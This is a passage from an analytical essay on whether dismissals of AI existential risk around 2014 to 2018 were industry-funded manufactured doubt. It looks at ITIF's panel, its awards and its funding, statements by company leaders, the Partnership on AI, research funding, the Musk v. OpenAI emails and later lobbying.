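Most of the best-known dismissals of AI risk came before Musk's speech to the governors, so the speech can't have caused them. The European resolution can't have caused the statements of 2014 to 2016 either. The charge fits the 2009 panel especially poorly, because its members doubted the risk eight years before Musk asked the governors for a regulator.

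Brooks's case is less simple, because his post appeared only weeks after Musk had mentioned oversight, and he might have been reacting to that. But according to Motherboard, he argued in the post that nobody was close to building an intelligent machine, partly because nobody knew how the brain worked in enough detail to copy it. In June 2016 he told the Boston radio station WBUR why he thought Musk and Hawking were wrong (*We Hardly Understand Anything*, 2016). After the governors' meeting he was still talking mainly about how hard AI is to build.

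A skeptic whose doubts came from fear of regulation should have become more dismissive as regulation became more likely, but neither Brooks nor Etzioni did. Brooks's main argument hardly changed. Etzioni had already called Musk "irresponsible, disingenuous" in a 2016 interview with Inverse, so his hostility didn't begin with the speech, and by September 2017 he was proposing his own rules. Two people are too few for a general conclusion.

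This test has a serious weakness because people can fear rules long before anyone proposes them. In 2016, for example, the AI100 panel expected pressure for regulation. Researchers could also remember how governments had treated other technologies and guess that frightened voters would ask for something similar. The dates rule out particular proposals as causes of earlier dismissals, but not a general fear of regulation.

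A better test would give two groups of AI researchers the same description of AI risk but different remedies. One group would read that the remedy was requiring a licence for every large experiment, and the other that it was more research money. If the first group rated the danger as less likely, dislike of the remedy would have affected their judgement of the risk. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on AI researchers during the dispute. Researchers' public statements are a poor substitute because each speaker chose which risk and which remedy to talk about.

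Opponents of regulation could also have made their case without calling superintelligence impossible. Ford argued against restrictions while accepting that the danger was real, and the White House council had explained why even justified fears would require little change in policy. Denial may still have been more persuasive, since a governor would probably find it easier to ignore an imaginary danger than a real one that might be fifty years away.

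## What did the think tank ITIF do, and who paid for it?

The closest known parallel to the tobacco campaign in these years is the work of ITIF, the Washington think tank whose president, Robert Atkinson, accused people worried about AI of Luddism. ITIF took money from technology companies and their trade associations. It told policymakers that human extinction by AI was a myth, and Atkinson openly worried that alarm would lead to AI research losing its funding. It is much harder to show that the money influenced these views.

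### The panel of June 2015

ITIF's panel met on 30 June 2015. The invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?*, contrasted the fears of Elon Musk and Bill Gates with the view that such fears were "hyperbolic nonsense". Atkinson was on the panel with Stuart Russell, Ronald Arkin, Nate Soares, who by then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

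None of the guests wanted to stop AI research. Soares said so, according to FedScoop, and complained that the field spent billions of dollars making machines more capable and very little making them conform to human goals. Arkin suggested afterwards that researchers applying for federal science grants should explain the social implications of their work, though he didn't want an ethics panel to review the explanations. Veloso doubted that anyone would soon combine abilities such as language and planning in one machine, and remarked that even a hair dryer carries some risk.

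Atkinson was the most strident speaker, according to the news site InsideSources. He wanted to double or even triple AI research, and he rebuked the other panelists for past statements that "suggest to policymakers and suggest to the media that we could all die". Soares answered that even a five percent chance of AI wiping out humanity would be "a huge frickin' deal".

Atkinson's reason, according to ITIF's own account of the event, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, was that too much talk of "doomsday scenarios" could "dry up funds for research" or create a backlash that would halt progress on AI. Because he raised funding at the panel, Russell and Tegmark's later complaint that he seemed to want researchers to hide risks to protect their funding is fairer than it looks from FedScoop's article alone.

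The complaint still goes further than anything Atkinson is known to have said. He objected to researchers telling policymakers that everyone could die. Someone who thinks that claim is false can object to it without wanting anyone to hide a real danger.

Atkinson also agreed with Russell that work should be happening now to build safety precautions into future AI, and he told the panel he supported funding for this research. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was and how to talk about it in public.

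### The Luddite Award

On 21 December 2015, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, a mock honour for the year's worst obstruction of technological progress. The nominees included "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, and campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons. ITIF invited the public to choose the winner in an online poll.

Gizmodo quoted Atkinson's case for the first nomination. He accepted that people could debate whether AI systems would ever become fully autonomous, but not whether it might happen soon. He thought it was "more like a century than a decade" away, so it was too early to worry. He also warned that the "negative campaign" against AI could dry up research funding, "other than money for how to control, rather than enable AI." The International Business Times quoted a similar claim that doomsday scenarios made it harder to support "more funding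 for AI research".

This is hard to reconcile with what Atkinson said in June. If safety work should be happening now, it can't be premature to worry about safety. He may have meant that engineers should make ordinary AI systems reliable and leave superintelligence for later, in which case the two statements would be consistent. But the remark about money for control suggests that he had come to see safety research partly as competition for funds.

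ITIF (2016) announced on 19 January that the alarmists had won with 27% of the vote. Atkinson said that neither Musk nor Stephen Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI, including research to make it safe. But he maintained that their warnings did harm because such talk "spooks policymakers and the public" and was likely to erode support for research, development and adoption.

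University researchers have the most to lose if research grants shrink, while slower adoption hurts the companies that sell AI products. Atkinson was therefore defending a commercial interest as well as an academic one in a press release.

### The five myths

ITIF made its fullest case in June 2016 with *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future* (Atkinson, 2016). It called five claims myths, namely that AI would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, destroy privacy, enable bias and abuse, and exterminate humanity. Atkinson answered the last claim by saying that people would be lucky if machines ever became smart enough to make them a sandwich.

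He gave several reasons, including that computer chips were improving more slowly than before and that progress in AI outside deep learning was modest. He thought machines and human minds were so different that even major advances were unlikely to produce anything with human imagination or adaptability. He also quoted Rodney Brooks, who thought that when people saw a machine do one thing well, they overestimated what else it could do. These were respectable arguments in 2016, and many AI researchers would have agreed with them.

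His last argument was weaker. He wrote that even if someone could build machines as intelligent as humans, people would stay in control because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe", and he compared this with how people treat every technology on the market. But the advocates mainly worried that builders might wrongly believe a system was safe, or might not know how to check. Products can also sell well before most buyers know they are harmful, as cigarettes did for decades.

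Atkinson warned of "a real risk that policymakers will seek to retard" the progress of AI. He asked them to follow an "innovation principle", under which governments assume that a new technology will be good on the whole and deal with risks if and when they arise. He contrasted this with the precautionary principle, which Castro (2017) defined in *Digital Decision-Making* as the rule that a new technology must be proven safe before anyone can use it.

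The innovation principle works well when harms start small and people can correct them. AI safety advocates believed superintelligence would be an exception because people might not get a chance to correct a mistake. The principle therefore suits AI only if Atkinson was already right that the extreme risk was negligible.

Atkinson also asked governments for significantly more money for AI research, including research to make AI "safer, more secure, and more transparent". This is an odd request from someone trying to convince the public that there is nothing to study. The tobacco companies also paid for research, but they used it to argue that nobody yet knew whether smoking caused disease. Atkinson thought he already knew the answer about superintelligence, and he didn't ask anyone to wait for safety research before reaching a conclusion.

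Atkinson presented the same five myths to a wider audience in his HuffPost article, *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*. He timed it for a White House discussion of AI's social and economic effects later that week, and this time he named Nick Bostrom as well as Musk, Gates and Hawking.

In both places he attributed motives to his opponents, describing them as a "diverse cast of critics, driven by fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance". This resembles both the tobacco executives' plan to accuse scientists of chasing research money and the charge against the skeptics themselves. An accusation of opportunism needs evidence whichever side makes it.

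### Testimony to lawmakers

Daniel Castro, the ITIF vice president who had opened the 2015 panel, testified about AI before a US Senate subcommittee on 12 December 2017. He said that for the foreseeable future, computers that fully mimicked the human brain would exist only in "scripts in Hollywood, and not labs in Silicon Valley". He argued that fears of AI wiping out humanity came from the idea that such machines were "feasible, imminent, and uncontrollable". Advocates did think such machines were feasible and perhaps uncontrollable, but many had said repeatedly that they didn't expect them soon.

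Castro said little else about superintelligence. He spent far more time on jobs, algorithmic bias, competition with China, and the European Union's new data protection law, which he thought would make AI more expensive and sometimes impractical. He opposed general rules requiring companies to explain their algorithms, and wanted federal and state regulators to look for rules that impeded commercial AI. Companies were dealing with these issues in 2017. His testimony shows that ITIF opposed AI regulation, but the rules it opposed had little to do with extinction.

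A few weeks later Atkinson testified before the Little Hoover Commission, a California state oversight body. In his written testimony, *Economic and Labor Force Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Atkinson 2018), he said AI with general human-level intelligence had "about as much chance" of emerging within a century as an asteroid had of destroying the earth.

By 2018, Atkinson sounded much more confident that advanced AI was far off. In December 2015 he had said that it was debatable whether fully autonomous AI would ever arrive, and that it was probably about a century away. By January 2018 he considered human-level AI almost impossible within a century, although he knew that AI had since learned to play Go. Regulation had become more likely over the same period. Musk had asked the governors for a regulator, and Atkinson complained in his testimony that many people now wanted to slow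 technology down by regulating or taxing it.

Unlike Brooks and Oren Etzioni, Atkinson sounded more dismissive as regulation approached, as someone who feared regulation might. His statements are still weak evidence that he feared it, because he was speaking at a hearing about employment and may have meant the asteroid only as a figure of speech. Fully autonomous machines also aren't quite the same as machines with human-level intelligence. Without a record of his private views, we can't tell whether his belief changed or only his wording.

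### Who paid ITIF?

Almost all of ITIF's money came from donations. From March 2015 to February 2016, a period that included the panel and the award, it received about $3.47 million in contributions, according to ITIF's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2016). The following year, which included the report on the five myths, it received $3.61 million in contributions out of total revenue of $3.69 million, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2017).

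These totals don't identify the donors, and American law doesn't require a charity like ITIF to name them publicly. But some donors have to report their gifts, and in February 2017 Gizmodo used those reports to list what four trade associations had given ITIF in the tax years 2011 to 2014.

| Trade association | Main members | Given to ITIF, 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| CTIA | Wireless companies | $235,000 |
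| National Cable & Telecommunications Association | Cable and telecom companies | $220,000 |
| Information Technology Industry Council | Technology firms, including Amazon and Facebook | $199,015 |
| Motion Picture Association of America | Film studios | $174,000 |

The four gifts totalled about $828,000, or $207,000 a year. That is roughly 6% of the $3.57 million in contributions that ITIF reported for the year ending in February 2015. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members had the most obvious stake in AI, gave about $50,000 a year. Google also listed ITIF among the organisations it had supported, and The New York Times reported in 2007 that Cisco and IBM were donors. Nobody has published the size of Google's gifts in these years.

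No known payment was for work on AI risk. The trade associations' gifts in the table all date from tax years that mostly came before the panel, and the two largest came from industries more concerned with broadband rules. The only grant with a clearly stated purpose came from a private foundation. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* (2017) records $60,000 for general operating support, awarded in September 2017, after ITIF had held its panel and published its report.

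An ITIF spokesperson told Gizmodo that no supporter provided more than a single-digit percentage of the budget and that donors had no say in its analysis, comparing the arrangement to a newspaper that keeps its advertising department away from its editors. If the figure is right, ITIF could have survived the loss of any one donor, so a single company would have struggled to dictate what it published. But if twenty technology companies each gave 4%, together they would provide 80% of the budget, and ITIF might hesitate to publish work that went against their shared interests.

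Donors also choose think tanks whose opinions they already like. If ITIF had always favoured light regulation, a company that wanted the same could fund it and ask for nothing. The money might help ITIF publish more without changing what it said.

A company's name on a donor list proves little about why it gave, as a later ITIF list shows. A July 2026 copy of ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia among the organisations that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. It also lists Anthropic, an AI company whose leaders often warn about AI risk, and Musk's company SpaceX. Presumably neither gives money to ITIF because ITIF once called people like Musk alarmists. The list doesn't show who funded ITIF in 2015, before Anthropic existed.

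### The five tests

The histories of tobacco and climate denial suggest five things to look for: private knowledge of the risk, contrary public statements, payment for doubt, coordination and hidden sponsorship. Exxon and Brown & Williamson privately knew their products were harmful, but no document shows that anyone at ITIF, or any of its donors, privately believed superintelligence was dangerous. The closest thing to an admission is Atkinson's support for safety research, but he expressed it in front of an audience, and people can want safer AI without expecting it to kill everyone.

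ITIF certainly denied the danger in public, but without evidence that anyone there believed otherwise, the test for contrary statements isn't met either. Atkinson's inconsistent remarks don't change this, because he contradicted himself in public.

The payment test gives a more mixed result. Companies with an interest in AI gave money to ITIF, which spread doubt about AI risk, and that is enough to establish a conflict of interest. But ITIF was founded in 2006, years before the dispute, and worked on many subjects, whereas the tobacco companies created their research committee to deal with the cancer scare. No known grant agreement or email shows that a donor paid for the panel, the award or the report because of what ITIF would say about AI risk.

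There is little sign of coordination. In the 2016 report, Atkinson publicly thanked six people for their input, including Brooks, whose robot company he named, and two ITIF staff members. Think tanks ordinarily ask sympathetic experts to comment on drafts. The panel is evidence against a coordinated campaign, because ITIF gave Russell and Soares a platform in Washington. A public debate in 2015 probably did more to make AI risk look respectable than to discredit it. Tobacco companies, by contrast, presented the science as a debate between two sides to weaken a finding that scientists were coming to accept.

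ITIF put its own name on the invitation, the award and the report, and Atkinson signed his articles, but ITIF's donors were less visible. Gizmodo pointed out that many journalists quoted ITIF without mentioning its industry funding. FedScoop and InsideSources both omitted it when they covered the panel, as did Gizmodo's own critical article about the Luddite nominees. Readers therefore lacked a fact that would have helped them weigh Atkinson's opinion, but the journalists deserve part of the blame, and nobody has shown that a donor used ITIF to hide its own involvement.

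### A think tank that liked new technology

The strongest point in ITIF's defence is that it treated AI risk much as it treated other worries about technology. ITIF launched the Luddite Awards in January 2015, and its targets included opponents of genetically modified crops and smart electricity meters (ITIF 2015). The main winners were state governments that had stopped Musk's company, Tesla, from selling cars directly to customers, according to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*. ITIF therefore sided with Tesla a year before it gave Musk the award.

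The other nominees for 2015 also suggest that ITIF objected to nearly any restriction on innovation, whether or not it affected its funders. One nominee was the Federal Communications Commission, for its rules on broadband, and that choice would have pleased the cable and wireless companies that gave money to ITIF. But ITIF also nominated Wyoming for restricting citizen science and Ohio for banning red light cameras, and it is hard to see what a cable company would gain from either. The report on the nominees complained that opponents of innovation wanted a world "largely free of risk" (ITIF, 2015).

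ITIF had a general theory of fears about new technologies, which it called the "panic cycle" and first described in a 2015 report on privacy. According to the theory, activists make exaggerated claims, journalists and politicians spread them, and the fear grows until people become familiar with the technology and move on. Atkinson described this cycle to the California commission and placed AI in the stage of rising panic.

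The panic cycle theory makes it more believable that ITIF was sincere, since ITIF had reached its view of technological alarm without any special reason to protect AI. But it also makes ITIF an unreliable source on whether AI was dangerous. The theory has no stage at which the alarmists turn out to be right, so Atkinson could have applied it in the same way to a false alarm or a real one. A legislator who knew this would learn very little from his testimony about superintelligence, even if no company had ever funded ITIF.

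## Did technology companies organise doubt about AI risk?

Nobody has published evidence that technology companies planned or paid for a campaign of doubt about AI risk in 2014–2017. The companies had far more money than ITIF and more to lose from regulation. But their leaders contradicted one another in public, and the known research payments were mostly for work on other subjects.

### What company leaders said

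Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, played down the risk more than once. In March 2016 he told an audience at Columbia University that people had little to fear from the rapid growth of AI and that computers running amok were the stuff of movies (Roberts 2016, *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*).

That June he made the case at more length with Sebastian Thrun, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars. *Let’s Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidt and Thrun, 2016) compared fears of AI with early fears about electricity and the Kodak camera that faded once millions of people used the technology. The comparison has the same weakness as ITIF's "panic cycle", because it doesn't allow for fears that turn out to be right.

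But Schmidt and Thrun also wrote that doomsday scenarios were "worth thoughtful consideration". They said Google was researching how to ensure that people could interrupt an AI system whenever they needed to, a problem advocates had been raising for years. The research may have been good publicity, but by mentioning it they also acknowledged that the problem was real enough to work on. A company trying to deny the danger, as tobacco companies denied the danger of cigarettes, would have been unlikely to advertise its work on preventing it.

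In January 2015, two prominent Microsoft figures disagreed about the risks of AI. Eric Horvitz, who led the company's main research laboratory, rejected the fear that people would lose control of AI. "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen," he said, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*. He expected developers to be "very proactive" about how they used AI systems. Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, sided with Elon Musk.

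Alphabet was divided too. Shane Legg, a co-founder of its subsidiary DeepMind, had said in 2015 that people should prepare for very capable AI. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, told The New York Times in 2018 that he found both Musk's and Mark Zuckerberg's views extreme. The article, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), also quoted him as saying that people should use the present calm to prepare "for when things get serious in the decades to come". By then DeepMind had a group working on AI safety.

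The tobacco companies repeated a single message for decades, but anyone trying to organise doubt about AI risk would have had to explain why Alphabet's own laboratory was preparing for that risk.

### Zuckerberg and Musk

The motives of Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, have attracted more speculation than those of any other skeptic. He is also one of the few skeptics for whom it is publicly known how they acted in private on AI risk.

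On 19 November 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto. Two of Facebook's top AI researchers and two other executives joined them. The Facebook group tried to convince Musk that he was wrong about AI, but he did not change his mind. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," he said, according to Yann LeCun, who was there.

The dinner is evidence that Facebook's people were not hiding their real views in public. No reporters or legislators were there, and they still argued that Musk was mistaken. If Zuckerberg had secretly shared Musk's fears, it would have been odd for him to spend an evening trying to talk Musk out of them.

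It is only modest evidence, though. Metz relied on LeCun's memory of a conversation more than three years earlier, and neither Zuckerberg nor Musk would discuss it in detail. Facebook may also have had a business reason to want a famous critic of AI to calm down. Musk had suggested some oversight of AI the month before, so regulation could have been on his hosts' minds, but Metz reported no discussion of it. And the dinner can't show whether Facebook's interests had biased Zuckerberg's sincere beliefs.

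A few weeks later, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. Musk kept warning about AI even though his own business depended on it.

Musk and Zuckerberg quarrelled publicly in July 2017. About a week after Musk asked the governors for a regulator, Zuckerberg made his "pretty irresponsible" remark in a live video. IT Pro's *Musk slams Zuckerberg for his "limited" understanding of AI* presented the remark as an answer to Musk's speech, although Fortune (2017) noted that Zuckerberg had not singled him out. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding was limited, and Zuckerberg later publicly mentioned that a Facebook AI paper had won an award at a leading conference.

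The timing suggests fear of regulation as a possible motive, but Zuckerberg had already held the same opinion at the dinner, more than two and a half years before Musk's speech. His public reason was that alarm could delay the benefits of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* (2017), he accused pessimists of arguing against "being able to better diagnose people when they're sick". He also mentioned self-driving cars. Neither was an important business for Facebook, but both were easier to defend in public than targeted advertising, which was important to the company.

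Metz also described a private conference that Amazon and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, held in Palm Springs in March 2018. Rodney Brooks debated the writer Sam Harris, who had warned that competition between developers might leave too little time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," Brooks told him, according to a recording that The New York Times obtained. Oren Etzioni then said on stage that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

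Brooks and Etzioni were therefore at least as dismissive in front of an invited audience as they had been in print. The event wasn't confidential, since the audience included people from the industry. But Amazon was giving a prominent advocate a platform, and if the two skeptics had been hiding their fears, they wouldn't have needed to attack him so hard.

### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced a joint non-profit called the Partnership on AI. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, helped to lead it. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote that the members hoped to "advance public understanding of AI" and agree on best practices for difficult ethical questions. Each of the five companies had a representative on the ten-member board, according to Fortune (2016).

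The Partnership looks a little like the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which rival companies also set up when the public was becoming alarmed about their products. So whether its founders wanted to forestall regulation bears on the charge that technology companies organised doubt about AI risk.

There is some evidence that technology companies organised doubt about AI risk. Four weeks before the Partnership on AI launched, The New York Times reported on the companies' talks in *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. The reporter wrote that people in the industry worried about regulators creating "rules around their A.I. work" and were therefore planning a "self-policing organization". Four people involved in creating the group described its aims anonymously, but the reporter did not attribute the remark about regulators to any of them.

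The newspaper was more tentative at the launch, when it said the companies wanted to ease public fears and "perhaps ease corporate anxiety" about government regulation (reprinted in *High tech partnership to ease public anxiety about computers and robots*, 2016). The "perhaps" suggests that the reporter inferred the second motive.

Horvitz, who chaired the Partnership with Suleyman, came closest to confirming it. He told the Washington newspaper The Hill that some anxiety about AI was "misplaced" and that poor understanding could "lead to poor decisions", according to The American Spectator's *Artificial Intelligence Is Here*. He also said an "echo chamber of anxiety" was one reason he and his colleagues had started the group. He didn't say whose decisions worried him, but he may well have had governments in mind.

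The founders said the Partnership did "not intend to lobby government". The American Spectator pointed out that its members could still lobby separately or through other industry groups.

Some of the founders probably hoped to prevent regulation. But self-policing is an awkward way to deny a risk, because a company that wants to police itself has to say that there is something to police and that it can be trusted to do it. The regulation the companies had in mind also seems to have had little to do with superintelligence. According to The New York Times, their early meetings were about jobs, transport and warfare.

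The Partnership's membership makes it less likely that talking about jobs was a way of drawing attention away from catastrophe. LeCun was among the leaders, but so was Suleyman, whose company took the long-term risk seriously and had at first asked to take part separately. Another leader, Francesca Rossi of IBM, sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute. The tobacco companies, by contrast, did not put their leading critics' advisers in charge of their research committee. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) reported that the institute called the Partnership "exciting".

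### What the companies asked of governments

The companies also opposed regulation openly. When the White House asked for comments on AI in 2016, Facebook's James Hairston urged the government to keep "a light-touch regulatory approach focused on consumers and outcomes", consult industry regularly, and give adequate consideration to security and privacy.

In October 2017 the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that had given money to ITIF, published principles for AI after a year of work with its member companies. The council asked governments to "use caution before adopting new laws", according to Associations Now (2017). The law blog Inside Privacy reported that the council also accepted that industry had an obligation to minimise the risks of AI, design safe systems and prevent misuse.

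These were ordinary requests from companies that didn't want new rules, and the companies made them in their own names. The requests are strong evidence of a conflict of interest but weak evidence of manufactured doubt, because neither Hairston's comment nor the council's advice depended on superintelligence being impossible.

BSA, a trade association for software companies whose members included Apple, IBM and Microsoft, came closer to the subject. It told a US Senate subcommittee that the AI products on the market bore "no resemblance" to the robots that take over cities in films. This was true, and most advocates would have agreed, because they were worried about systems that nobody had built yet. An inattentive senator might have taken it as reassurance about future systems too. But it was one accurate sentence at the start of a statement, which is very different from the tobacco industry's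 decades of denial.

### Who paid for research?

Technology companies paid for research that could help them with regulators. The best-known accusation came in July 2017, when the Campaign for Accountability, a Washington watchdog group, published a list of 329 public policy papers that it said Google had funded in some way since 2005. The Wall Street Journal reported at the same time that Google had paid professors between $5,000 and $400,000 for work that supported its positions, and that some had not disclosed the money.

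Google called the list highly misleading. It objected that the campaigners had counted work connected to any organisation Google had ever donated to. It also pointed out that the Campaign for Accountability had taken money from Oracle, which was fighting Google in court. Several academics on the list said that Google had not paid for their papers. The total of 329 is therefore a poor measure of how much research Google bought, although the dispute doesn't refute the newspaper's evidence on individual payments.

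Either way, the papers were mostly about antitrust, privacy, copyright and similar questions. Google had urgent reasons to care about those. Two weeks before the list appeared, the European Commission had fined it €2.4 billion in an antitrust case. Google faced no comparable case about superintelligence, and no paper on the list is known to dismiss AI risk.

Facebook paid the consulting firm Analysis Group for a study of AI's economic impact, and the consultants disclosed this in their first footnote. In *Global Economic Impacts Associated with Artificial Intelligence*, Chen, Christensen and colleagues estimated that AI would add between $1.49 trillion and $2.95 trillion to the world economy over ten years. They based this range on comparisons with earlier technologies, such as broadband and mobile phones. A more cautious method, based on investment in AI firms, gave a lower bound of about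 $360 billion.

A company facing regulation would find a figure in the trillions useful. The consultants also played down the fear of lasting unemployment, and one of the articles they cited was by ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson. Facebook belonged to a trade association that funded ITIF, so a legislator who read both the consultants and Atkinson might have taken theirs for independent opinions about jobs, although Facebook had helped pay for both.

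But the subject was growth and employment. Chen and colleagues didn't need to deny that AI could become very capable, and their estimates gave Facebook a reason not to deny it. They wrote that "strong AI", meaning robots with human-like mental abilities, would bring larger economic gains than weaker systems, which they would not have done if they were trying to persuade the public that such machines were a fantasy.

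Horvitz, a Microsoft executive, funded Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI. In 2016, while he was helping to set up the Partnership on AI, the study's panel doubted that superhuman robots were possible. Peter Stone, a panel member, told The New York Times that leaving out the idea of a "singularity", in which machines surpass and possibly threaten humans, was "a conscious decision not to give credence to this".

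Stone's remark shows that the panel thought about the effect its report would have on readers. Leaving out the danger would be guarded speech if the panel's members had privately believed in it, but nothing suggests that they did, and authors routinely leave out ideas they think are wrong. There is also no sign that Horvitz asked for the omission. His own 2014 outline for the study listed the loss of control of AI systems among the topics it should examine, which is evidence against the idea that he wanted to buy silence on the subject.

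*The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2021 paper by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, made the most explicit comparison with the tobacco industry. It argued that large technology companies fund universities for some of the same reasons that tobacco companies did: to look responsible, to influence events and research questions, and to find academics who already agree with them. This appears to be the study that Max Tegmark recommended to a journalist at *Jacobin* in 2023.

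Abdalla and Abdalla wrote about the ethics of AI in general and the independence of academics who advise governments. Jacobin's writer applied their argument to the danger that AI might "end all human life". It is reasonable to ask whether the argument extends that far, but the claim needs its own evidence. A similar pattern of funding can't show that the companies knew of a danger or paid anyone to deny it. Academics also don't always agree with their funders. Ryan Calo, for example, criticised the industry while his laboratory took Microsoft's money.

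### The emails in Musk v. OpenAI

Internal documents settled the argument over whether tobacco companies had organised doubt about the harms of smoking. The closest equivalents for AI are Musk's and OpenAI's emails from 2015 to 2017, many of which the two sides have published since Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose.

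In May 2015 Sam Altman, later a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory in which safety would be a "first-class requirement".

In the same message, Altman discussed an open letter in favour of regulation. He wanted to release it once the laboratory was under way and explain that he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. He also offered to leave Musk's name off. Musk agreed. So two people about to start an AI company were privately planning to ask for AI regulation. Altman had already called for it publicly that year on his blog, where he described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

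In September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis might create an AI "dictatorship", but they also worried that Musk might gain the same kind of power. Unlike Exxon in its files, OpenAI's founders expressed alarm both in private and in public.

The emails do show one gap between public and private statements, on openness. OpenAI had told the public that it would share its research freely. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI, and that sharing everything was useful in the meantime for recruiting. Musk replied, "Yup." Private emails can therefore reveal this kind of gap, but none of those that have attracted public attention shows anyone voicing doubts about AI risk in public for practical reasons while privately thinking otherwise.

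These emails are a poor place to look for evidence of a campaign, however. Musk and Altman were advocates of taking AI risk seriously, and the lawyers on each side chose emails to help show who had betrayed whom. The people who might have planned a campaign of doubt worked at companies such as Facebook and Google, and no court has forced those companies to release their internal discussions of superintelligence from these years. A plan in their files could easily have stayed secret, so its absence from the emails makes a campaign only slightly less likely.

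### Lobbying in 2025 and 2026

Companies behaved differently once legislators proposed binding rules for the most capable AI systems. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI developers from a growing number of state laws. That August, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans. Meta, formerly Facebook, set up its own political funds.

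Other companies took the opposite side. In September 2025 Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, endorsed a California bill that required large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

The 2025 spending against regulation shows that some people in the industry will spend heavily when a law threatens them, but it does not prove that technology companies organised doubt about AI risk in 2014–2017. No such law existed then, and neither did the products it would have covered. The fund's backers also mostly argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and help China. A person can believe that and still think superintelligence is dangerous, so the spending is better evidence of opposition to particular laws than of manufactured doubt about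 the risk.

Emails from 2015 show Altman and Musk deciding when to publish a letter asking for regulation. Someone who knew only about Brockman's political donations in 2025 might wrongly infer that OpenAI's founders had spent 2015 trying to keep the government away from AI.

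## Did people's views on AI risk follow their interests?

If interests drove skepticism, people with more to lose from alarm about AI should have been more skeptical than equally knowledgeable people with less to lose. For example, researchers at Google and Facebook should have dismissed AI risk more often than professors did. Nobody tested this properly between 2014 and 2017, but an open letter and several surveys allow a rough test, and most of the results don't fit the prediction.

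Even a clear difference between groups would be hard to interpret, because people choose their jobs partly based on what they already believe. As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 students finish doctorates in AI, and half of them are worried about AI risk. Technology companies hire 60 of the 100 unworried students but only 30 of the worried ones, who are less keen to apply, and universities hire everyone else. Two thirds of the company researchers (60 of 90) would then be unworried, compared with 36% of the university researchers (40 of 110). A large gap can therefore appear even if nobody changed their views because of their salary.

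### The signatories of the 2015 letter

The January 2015 open letter on AI research eventually collected more than 11,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute singled out 86 prominent signatories and gave an employer or affiliation for nearly all of them.

| Affiliation | Named signatories |
|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 13 |
| Microsoft, IBM, Facebook and Nvidia | 6 |
| Smaller AI and software companies | 8 |
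| Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Future of Humanity Institute | 10 |
| Everyone else, mostly university academics | 49 |

Nineteen of the 86, or 22%, worked for five large technology companies that would have suffered if the public had turned against AI. They included Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang. If these companies wanted to keep AI risk out of public discussion, they failed to stop some of their own senior staff from discussing it.

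But the count can't show whether company researchers were more or less willing to sign than academics. That would require knowing how many people in each group had the chance to sign and declined. The institute also chose which names to highlight, and had good reason to pick people from famous companies.

Seven of Google's 13 signatories worked at DeepMind, whose founders were worried about AI before Google bought the company. According to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, the founders had made an AI ethics board a condition of joining Google. So the large number of signatories from Google may reflect its purchase of DeepMind more than the views of its other employees.

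A signature is also a poor measure of belief, since skeptics such as Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni signed. Alexander quoted LeCun as saying that people should think about an AI uprising and design precautions, even if it was very unlikely and very far off. A researcher could agree with that and sign without accepting that AI risk deserved much attention now.

### What experts said anonymously

Surveys are better evidence than signatures because people can answer them without their employers or funders finding out. Etzioni's 2016 poll, which he used to argue against Nick Bostrom, was anonymous. That March, AAAI sent it to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for important contributions, usually made over at least ten years. The only question was when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, which the poll defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best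 human brains in practically every field".

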